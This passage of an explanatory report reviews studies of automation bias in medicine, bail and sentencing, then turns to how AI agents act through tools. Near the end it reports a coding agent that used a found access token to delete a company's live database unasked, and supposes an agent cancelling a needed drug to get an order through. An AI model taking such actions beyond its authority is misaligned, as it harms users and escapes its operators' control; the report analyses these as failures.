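| Unbiased flag | 80 / 94 | 0.99 / 1.14 | 1.01 / 0.78 |
| Biased flag | 79 / 97 | 1.12 / 1.02 | 0.79 / 0.83 |

Participants without AI advice showed no significant bias. Biased instructions produced a clear bias in both clinicians and non-experts, but biased flags did not. Adam and colleagues note that they described race and religion openly in the text, so a subtler cue, such as a name or an accent, might have revealed some bias even without AI.

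They also measured how much a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that a participant would do so. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Advice | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased instruction | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) |
| Biased instruction | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) |
| Unbiased flag | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) |
| Biased flag | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |

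This is the firmer of the two findings about flags, because the intervals for instructions and flags are far apart when the advice is biased. In the first table, however, the intervals for the clinicians' race ratios are 1.06 to 2.25 with biased instructions and 0.76 to 1.65 with biased flags. They overlap too much to establish that flags reduced racial bias among clinicians, although the results suggest it.

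Good advice also had less effect when it was given as a flag. An unbiased instruction nearly tripled the odds of calling the police, but an unbiased flag raised them by only about 50% among clinicians and had no clear effect on non-experts. Clinicians followed the unbiased flags to some extent and ignored the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased flags because the biased model recommended calling the police more often, which they found unreasonable. If so, a model with less obvious bias might have misled them even with flags.

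The experiment used a flag rather than a probability, so it didn't test scores in the strict sense. A doctor who sees "12%" has more information than one who sees a flag, but she has to decide whether 12% is high.

### When a recommendation helps

In emergencies, a doctor may have little time to work out what a description of the situation implies. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied decisions under time pressure with 35 medical providers from six health systems. Each had limited time to decide whether 12 simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical intervention. They had no AI support for some patients, and for others they had a display that summarised the patient's information as it came in, either alone or followed by a recommendation. The researchers simulated the AI and made some of its recommendations wrong.

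Providers made more correct decisions with the summary and recommendation than with no support. The summary alone didn't significantly improve their decisions. The difference between the two displays wasn't significant either, so the recommendation may have added little to the summary, and the result doesn't necessarily contradict the icing experiment. With 35 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Neither display slowed providers down.

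The timing of the recommendations may have limited the harm from the wrong ones. They appeared at the end of each case, when many providers had already formed a view, and some used them to check it. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with non-experts in which order also mattered. In one, people saw an AI's risk prediction first, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. In the other, people decided first and then saw a recommendation, and those with more time were more likely to change their minds and accept it. Under time pressure, people in both experiments tended to stay with whatever came first. A hurried doctor who sees the advice before seeing the patient may therefore be especially likely to follow it.

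### How much harm wrong advice does

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten of these supposed AI ratings were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

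| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists never rated mammograms without a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Sánchez adds that no patient's care depended on the ratings, and the 30% error rate was far higher than in real systems. The high error rate could have changed the result in either direction. Rarer mistakes would do less damage in total, but Rovira and colleagues' results suggest each one might be more misleading.

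The review also describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors by Taib and colleagues (2026). Ten readers from the breast-screening programme of Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Skitka's students similarly overlooked events that the aid had not flagged.

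Some of this loss may persist when the AI is off. In four Polish endoscopy centres, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI. After AI came into routine use, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. This was a before-and-after comparison over a few months, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

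Experiments that deliberately include many AI errors show that wrong advice can mislead people, but not whether the AI does more harm than good. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Screening therefore found more cancers overall with AI, even if the AI caused radiologists to miss some. Cancers discovered between screening rounds were no more common with AI.

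### Physicians and chatbots

A chatbot's diagnosis is harder to check than a mark on an X-ray, because a doctor may have to repeat much of the reasoning to find a mistake. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half were given the original recommendations. The other half were given recommendations that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the six cases.

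Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each participant was in, graded the answers on the quality of the diagnoses, the evidence and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given flawed advice also made a correct first-choice diagnosis less often, by 18.3 percentage points after adjustment.

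The effect of a single wrong recommendation was probably larger than this. If the errors harmed performance only on the three cases that contained them, the average drop on those cases was about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. However, the comparison group received good advice rather than none, so part of the difference is help that the other group didn't get.

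Wrong advice still influenced physicians in the trial after they had taken the course. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because all the participants had taken it.

Another experiment did compare advice with no advice. McKnight's Senior Living reports that clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly on their own. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

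Doctors also make some of the same mistakes as an AI without seeing its advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced possible diagnoses, but the doctors saw them in only some consultations, chosen at random.

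When the assistant was wrong and the doctors could see its suggestions, their first diagnosis agreed with it 55.8% of the time. When they couldn't see its suggestions, their first diagnosis still agreed with it 38.8% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms had misled both. Counting every shared mistake as automation bias would therefore have greatly overstated the bias. The difference of 17 percentage points is the best estimate of the advice's effect, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

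Overall, doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the doctors could not consult other sources in either condition. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

People can also defer too much to other people. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021), which Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

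### Warnings, explanations and confidence signals

Telling people to check the advice has a poor record. In a second experiment with the flying task, Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. She told some participants that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told others that they had to. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

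Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" made a difference to either kind of error. Participants who had learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions. Those who had learned only that they could check followed 3.84, and those who had learned that they must check followed 3.31. Even with the best training, people followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and none of the training reduced errors of omission. It may be easier to check an instruction on the screen than to keep looking for unannounced events.

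Explanations might make wrong advice easier to recognise. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with medical images. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

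| Form of the answer | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% for the first on the list; 80% for all five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

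The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Less directive advice does not always encourage people to think for themselves. The ranked list, perhaps the most surprising result, includes alternatives and looks less like an instruction than a single diagnosis does, yet radiologists were much more likely to adopt its first entry when that entry was wrong.

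Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate in that form. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three forms were equally right or equally wrong, this advantage disappeared. That comparison leaves out the cases where the choice of form made the most difference, so it can't show whether radiologists benefited from reading the reasoning or just from a better diagnosis. In the experiment that McKnight's Senior Living describes, explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost to the biased model, a gain that could be due to chance.

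A different approach is to tell the reader how far to trust each piece of advice. In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families.

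Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show how much each cue contributed, because no group saw only one of them. The benchmark figure may have had no effect, since it was the same for every case and couldn't help physicians tell a right recommendation from a wrong one. But it could have made them more careful in general.

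It's also unclear whether the traffic light improved the physicians' judgement or just gave them a second opinion. A red light meant that three other models rated the recommendation poorly, and a physician could use that information without thinking any harder about the patient. A second opinion would still be useful in a hospital, provided the other models recognise the mistakes that matter. Researchers planted the errors in the trial, but models trained on similar data may be worse at recognising errors they would have made themselves, and a green light beside one of these errors could make the physician more confident in it.

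### Ignoring good advice

*Under-reliance* is the opposite mistake, in which people reject or ignore advice that would have improved their decisions. One sign of it is that a person does worse with an AI than the AI does alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work on up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources. Sánchez's review attributes the trial to Goh and colleagues and reports that the model, GPT-4, had a median score of 92% alone.

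The physicians had access to a system that did much better than they did, but gained little or nothing from it. The confidence interval for their gain ran from −4 to 8 points, so a modest benefit is possible. The researchers suggest that some physicians held on to their first ideas and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. They also suggest that physicians may have written poor prompts and so may never have received the good advice. The researchers did not measure how often each of these happened.

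The results are consistent with those of Qazi and colleagues. A physician can dismiss a correct suggestion because it conflicts with her first idea and accept a wrong one because it sounds plausible. Both are failures to tell good advice from bad, and a general change in trust will reduce one but increase the other. Mastrianni and colleagues note that requiring people to commit to a provisional decision before they see a recommendation can make them less willing to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong. People also find such systems less useful.

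Frequent false alarms make it especially hard to judge how much to rely on a system. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted, warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, which Sánchez also reviews, found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors who learn from experience that most alerts are false might well start to ignore them. People who have to approve an agent's actions one after another can get into a similar habit.

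A doctor who dismisses every alert because most are false may be making a serious mistake. If 12% of alerts are correct and the hospital treats patients who have at least a 10% chance of infection, it would want her to act on those alerts. To judge whether she relies on the system too little, the hospital needs to compare the share of alerts that are correct with its treatment threshold.

In ordinary practice, under-reliance can be hard to tell from healthy independence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot called PreA with real patients. The researchers compared clinical notes from physicians who had PreA's help with notes from those who didn't. A classifier barely beat chance at telling the two sets apart, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The researchers see this as strong evidence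 that physicians did not simply copy the chatbot. However, the notes would also look alike if physicians had ignored it, or if it had mostly suggested what they would have done anyway.

Sánchez proposes that hospitals study how often doctors override a system's recommendations, but warns against using that rate alone as a measure of performance. A rate near zero could mean that doctors accept everything without thinking, or that the system is accurate and the cases are easy, while a high rate could come from careful doctors or from tired ones who have stopped reading the alerts. The design that Cusacovich and colleagues used would be more informative because it compares doctors who see the advice with doctors who don't. A hospital could record the system's recommendation for every patient, hide it from the doctor in a random sample of cases, and have independent experts review the decisions.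 If doctors' decisions matched wrong advice more often when they saw it than when it was hidden, they would be relying on it too much. If seeing right advice made no difference to their decisions, even in cases that doctors often got wrong without it, they would be relying on it too little.

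## What happened when judges and caseworkers were given risk assessments

In most of the experiments described so far, people received a recommendation together with the information behind it, so it is hard to tell which influenced them. Kentucky introduced the two separately. Judges already had access to risk levels when the state began giving them recommendations based on those levels in 2011.

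After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and whether they must first pay money bail. In Kentucky, a court officer phoned the judge within a day, described the case and got a decision in a few minutes. The officer could also mention the defendant's risk level, which came from a checklist that predicted missed court dates and new arrests. Defendants got points for things like pending cases and earlier missed court dates. A total of 0–5 meant low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high, and the judge heard the level but not the points.

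On 8 June 2011, a new state law advised judges not to require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It gave no advice about high-risk defendants, and the checklist stayed the same. Judges could depart from the advice by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

A judge who already knows that a defendant's risk is moderate learns nothing more about the defendant from a recommendation based only on that risk level. If recommendations affected decisions only by giving judges information, the new recommendations should have made no difference.

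Albright tested this on about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, using two designs. The first, differences-in-differences, compares the change among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants over the same period, so anything that affected all defendants equally cancels out. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, among defendants the advice covered.

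The second design uses only defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. After the law, the chance of release without money bail was 12.7 percentage points higher at a score of 13 than at 14. Part of this gap was unrelated to the advice, because the judge also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just above the boundary were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, which leaves 6.2 points for the advice. Since 16% of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail, this was an increase of roughly 40%.

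The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the 6.2 points came from the score if some judges had ignored it before. Albright estimated how often judges had already used the risk level by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the advice is the same on both sides. A "low" label instead of a "moderate" one raised the chance of release without money bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. The earlier effect was 80% as large, which suggests that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases, assuming that the remaining judges would have responded to it in the same way.

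The "moderate" label itself could have accounted for at most 8.1 points at the upper boundary, so the correction for the other 20% is at most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. The effect of the advice was therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a rise of 30–40% for these marginal cases. This range doesn't account for statistical uncertainty, and the figures from before the law come from less than three months of cases.

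Albright also looked at defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. A judge should be able to see that such defendants are low-risk without a checklist, but their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Cover for a mistake

Albright's explanation is that once the state had recommended release, judges could share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature. If a judge releases someone without money bail and they commit a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but if the judge requires money and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether they would have behaved.

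McLaughlin and Spiess's model, which adds a personal penalty for mistakes made against advice, leads to the same result as Albright's. Suppose a judge counts a needless detention as a loss of 1 and a release that ends in misconduct as a loss of 4. By the usual threshold formula, the judge releases anyone whose risk is below 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. In Albright's account, advice to release might halve the loss from a bad release to 2, which raises the threshold to 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. In McLaughlin and Spiess's, that loss stays at 4, but a needless detention against the advice adds a loss of 1, so the threshold is (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 4), also 33%.

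In both cases, the judge would now release a defendant with a 25% risk whom they would have detained before, even though their estimate of the risk is the same. The recommendation has changed the judge's preferences, whether or not it also changes their beliefs. Bail records can't show which account is right. Albright's seems to fit bail better, because needless detentions rarely come to light. But McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the extra penalty in their model from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the judge treats the recommended option as the point of comparison, a mistake made by going against it could feel worse even if nobody else notices.

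McLaughlin and Spiess treat this influence as a distortion because the judge in their model starts with the same priorities as the people who designed the advice, but real judges may have different priorities. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, interviewed judges, many of whom said that a release that goes wrong has larger consequences for them than a needless detention. Such a judge already detains too many people, and some protection from blame could bring their decisions closer to what the law intends.

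Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sex offenders that authorised longer sentences for those with high scores but did not authorise shorter ones for anyone. Sentences still fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores protected judges who wanted to be lenient. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender who featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s.

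The advice in Kentucky also had the authority of a statute. Judges might give less weight to the same advice if it came from a software company.

### Three scores and a matrix

More than 40 American counties use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk assessment instrument. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and it gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. It calculates all three from nine factors, mostly past convictions and missed court dates. Age is the only demographic factor.

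A county turns the scores into advice using a separate matrix, the Decision Making Framework, which combines the three scores with factors such as the type of charge, the county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct.

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of such a system in real courtrooms. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the defendant's criminal history only if the case number was even. The judge could release the defendant on a signature bond (a signed promise to return) or require cash bail.

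In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge gave signature bonds in 705 of the 948 cases with a printout and 705 of the 943 without one, about three-quarters of each. They also found little sign that the printout affected missed court dates or new crimes overall. There was weak evidence that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men.

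A later analysis by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, suggests that the judge did not ignore the printouts. They worked out what the tool advised in every case, including those in which the judge never saw it. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Judge gave a signature bond when the tool advised one | Judge required cash bail when the tool advised it | Judge and tool agreed |
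|---|---|---|---|
| Judge did not see the advice | 510 of 599 (85%) | 149 of 344 (43%) | 70% |
| Judge saw the advice | 543 of 613 (89%) | 173 of 335 (52%) | 76% |

Seeing the advice raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). It made the judge more lenient in some cases and stricter in others, and the two changes almost cancelled out.

### Judge alone, judge with the tool, tool alone

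More agreement is an improvement only if the advice is good. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as a mistake if the judge imposes cash bail on a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, or grants a signature bond to one who then gets into trouble. The court's records show only the second kind of mistake, because nobody knows how a defendant who faced cash bail would have behaved without it. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, and it affects almost every study of bail.

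Randomisation gets around it for one comparison. Let s be the share of defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of them either receives a signature bond, in which case the records show that they stayed out of trouble, or faces cash bail needlessly. So

needless cash bail = s − successful signature bonds

Nobody knows s, but it should be about the same in both groups, because the last digit of a case number is unrelated to the defendant. It therefore cancels out when one group's rate is subtracted from the other's. If 55% of all defendants without a printout and 57% of all defendants with a printout had a successful signature bond, the printout would have prevented needless cash bail for 2% of defendants.

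The printout made no significant difference to either kind of mistake. The estimates were fairly precise, but they came from interim data covering 12 months of a trial that enrolled cases for about 30 months.

The tool alone didn't decide any defendant's case in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data. Still, the tool would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge, with no clear difference in wrong releases. When the outcome was new violent crime, the judge was the better choice if a needless cash bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as a wrong release. For missed court dates, that ratio was 1.63. Below those ratios, the results didn't show which was better, and the tool was not shown to be better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

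They also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide the same cases. Its decisions were harsher than the judge's too. They asked it to weigh unnecessary incarceration against the risk of misconduct but did not specify how much weight to give each, so the model had to set its own threshold.

These results are stronger evidence against the advice than against the scores. If Dane County's matrix recommended cash bail only for higher scores, the tool would produce fewer needless cash bails without any change to its predictions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best rule for deciding when to show the judge the printout, with the aim of predicting new crimes. The best rule was to show the printout only for defendants with a violence flag and fairly high scores on both other scales, which would have reduced mistakes by about one percentage point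 compared with never showing it.

### Overrides

A judge can override advice either because they disagree about how risky a defendant is, or because they agree about the risk but want to release more or fewer people. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates the two reasons by comparing each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants.

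Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss a court date or are arrested again. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If 14 of those would have missed a court date or been arrested again, the judge has done worse than the algorithm. Leniency can't explain the difference, because both release 80 people. A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking but preferred a different cutoff would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm when it releases the same number of people.

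To make the comparison, Angelova and colleagues needed to know how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city that assigns judges to cases more or less at random. Among defendants below any given score, some judges release almost everyone, so the defendants they release behave roughly as the whole group would. The researchers extended the pattern across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone in the group.

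The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants, but the judges released 54% of these. They also detained 12% of those whom the tool would have released. Overall, these overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates.

About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better to choose their overrides at random. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

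The better judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to alarming cases. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants in other cases. They were more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

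Letting only the best judges override the tool would be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the best ones. The figures of 90% and 10% are more reliable because they describe the judges as a group.

In the Dane County trial, by contrast, the judge did better than the tool. The two studies covered different places and tools, and they also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the county's actual advice, including its strict cutoff. Both results could be right, because a tool can rank defendants better than most judges do and still recommend worse decisions than a judge would make alone, if the matrix's designers set the threshold in the wrong place.

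### Leniency to the young

Overrides are easier to call mistakes at bail than at sentencing. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, bail judges may legally consider only the risk of misconduct. At sentencing, judges also consider how much punishment a person deserves, so an override might be a mistake about risk or a deliberate choice to prioritize something else.

In the early 2000s, Virginia began using a risk assessment to recommend alternatives to prison or jail for low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Stevenson and Doleac found that the recommendations influenced judges. Defendants who scored just low enough for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed the recommendation in fewer than half of qualifying cases.

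The overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change, because shorter sentences for people with low scores offset longer ones for people with high scores. If judges had been locking up the wrong people, this shift should have reduced reoffending, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

Age explains at least part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so age has a large weight in the score. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable. Stevenson and Doleac compared what happened to young defendants with a simulation in which judges always followed the recommendations.

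| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

Judges therefore used their discretion to prevent most of the extra punishment that young people would have received if judges had followed the tool. It would be fairer to attribute these overrides to a difference in aims than to error, because the tool's designers had left out one of the judges' aims. In an analysis that counted only reoffending, the overrides would look like errors.

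Judges were also more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score. No accepted principle of sentencing supports this difference, whereas a judge can cite one to defend leniency towards a 19-year-old. In the courts that responded most to the tool, racial disparities in sentencing grew after its introduction, although there was no clear change statewide.

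Stevenson and Doleac suspect that reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions too. If so, researchers may have overestimated how badly judges predict risk. Angelova and colleagues considered whether judges had aims the law did not allow. They found similar results within groups of defendants of similar age, race, education and charge severity, so leniency to the young probably does not account for their 90% figure.

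If a state wants judges to be lenient with young defendants, it could build that into the advice, for example by setting a higher cutoff for those under 23. Judges would then have less reason to override the advice, and it would be easier to see whether their remaining overrides were mistakes.

### Wrong scores in child protection

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally tested what people do when a software fault makes a score wrong, which none of these studies shows. Staff there answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect, and decide which reports to investigate. A tool gives them a risk score based on the family's records, and for a time a fault caused it to miscalculate some of the scores.

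*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the ones they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's advice when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had not been told which scores to distrust, but they had the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they could notice independently when a score made little sense. The students in the flying experiment also had correct information and often followed the aid anyway, so access to other evidence is not always enough. Call screeners may do better because examining such evidence is the main part of their job.

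*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested whether a risk tool helped child-protection workers protect children. Workers had access to the tool for a random selection of reports. Children whose cases they reviewed with the tool later had fewer hospital stays for injuries than children whose cases they reviewed without it. This result is more encouraging than those from the courts, and hospital stays are a measure of harm that doesn't depend on what the workers decided to record.

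### Modest effects and Kentucky

In their 2026 review of research on judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessments have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. They give most weight to the trial in Dane County. They also cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found that risk assessments reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. That could be more than a modest effect, since it would cut an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%. But more than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias, so the figure deserves little confidence.

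The review does not cover Albright's study, which found a 30–40% rise in lenient decisions. That sounds more than modest, partly because it is a relative increase. For marginal cases in Kentucky, lenient decisions rose by about 5 or 6 percentage points from a low base of 16%. The effect at the cutoff in Virginia was also 6 points, and agreement in Dane County rose by 5.6 points. These figures measure different things, but they all suggest that advice changes the decision in roughly one in twenty borderline cases.

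The 15-point rise across all of Kentucky's low-risk and moderate-risk defendants is harder to dismiss. Some of it may have come from judges hearing risk levels for the first time, but the rise was just as large among obviously low-risk defendants, whose risk level judges already knew.

A more important difference is how far the advice departed from what judges were already doing. In Kentucky, 90% of defendants qualified for the recommendation of release without money bail, but only 32% of all defendants had been getting it. A cutoff of about 4 points, instead of 14, would have matched existing practice. Nearly all the disagreements were therefore cases where the advice favored release without money bail, and there were many of them. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge already agreed with the tool in 70% of cases, and the disagreements went both ways. Judges who were equally responsive to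 advice could therefore change the overall mix of decisions a lot in Kentucky and hardly at all in Dane County.

Albright studied what judges decided, while the Dane County analyses also covered whether those decisions were correct. Advice can change many decisions without making them more accurate, especially if it does so by changing whom people will blame for a bad outcome.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the high rate of overrides, and the declining use of the tool in Virginia, as evidence that judges do not rely too heavily on algorithms. This is reasonable if over-reliance means believing an algorithm too readily. The evidence is less reassuring if judges follow advice to protect themselves, because they can do that even when they doubt it, and training them to question the score would not remove the incentive.

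## What changes when a model acts through tools

A doctor who accepts a recommendation still has to carry it out, and she may notice a mistake as she does. For example, she may open the chart, see the patient's name and find that a colleague ordered the same drug an hour ago. When an agent carries out its own recommendation, these checks happen only if the agent makes them or someone has built them into the software.

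Suppose a hospital agent concludes, correctly, that the patient in bed nine needs antibiotics. The hospital has already given the language model a written description of each tool, including what it does and which details it needs. The order then goes through four steps:

1. The model writes a tool call. This consists of a function name, such as "order medication", and its arguments: the patient's number, the drug, the dose and the start time. So far it is only text.
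2. The software around the model, which engineers call the *harness*, reads the text and sends the request to the pharmacy's system.
3. The pharmacy's system accepts or rejects the request and returns a result, such as an order number or an error message.
4. The harness adds the result to the text that the model is working from, and the model continues with another tool call or a message to the doctor.

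An agent needs little more than an ordinary language model and a set of tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had only these and a minimal harness, with no planning module or memory.

The model's only information about the pharmacy is the text its tool calls return. The harness can easily reject a call that has no dose, but a call with the wrong dose looks just like a correct one.

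### A correct recommendation and a bad order

The agent could order the right drug for the wrong person. If it searches for the patient by surname and gets two results, it may copy the wrong patient number into the tool call. The pharmacy will accept the order, because the number belongs to a real patient. A system that also required a date of birth would catch many of these mistakes.

The record may also be out of date by the time the agent uses it. Suppose the agent reads the allergy list at 9:00, a nurse adds a penicillin allergy at 9:10, and the agent orders penicillin at 9:15. The model's context still contains the old list, with nothing to show that the chart has changed. The agent could read the list again just before ordering, or the pharmacy's system could refuse any order based on an old version of the chart.

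An agent can also have more access than authority. A hospital might authorise it to order antibiotics on one ward but let it log in with a senior doctor's account, which can order any drug for anyone. Something similar happened to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its coding agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, on a user's machine and used it to delete the company's live database. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, but it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The token gave access to the whole account, so Railway's system accepted the request.

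Finally, the agent may take another action to get the order through. If the pharmacy's software warns that the antibiotic interacts with the patient's blood thinner, the agent might cancel the blood thinner. The patient would get the right antibiotic but lose a drug she also needs.

### When the pharmacy doesn't answer

Duplicate orders are hard to prevent because the agent can't always tell whether an order went through. If it gets no reply, the order may have been lost, may have gone through without a confirmation, or may still be on its way, and the error message is the same in all three cases. If the agent sends the order again, the patient could get a double dose, and if it gives up, she could get nothing.

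*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents handle this problem. Nine recent models carried out office tasks, such as billing customers and sending emails, on six simulated services that sometimes failed. Across 25,930 runs, Li checked the agents' actions against a complete record of what had taken effect.

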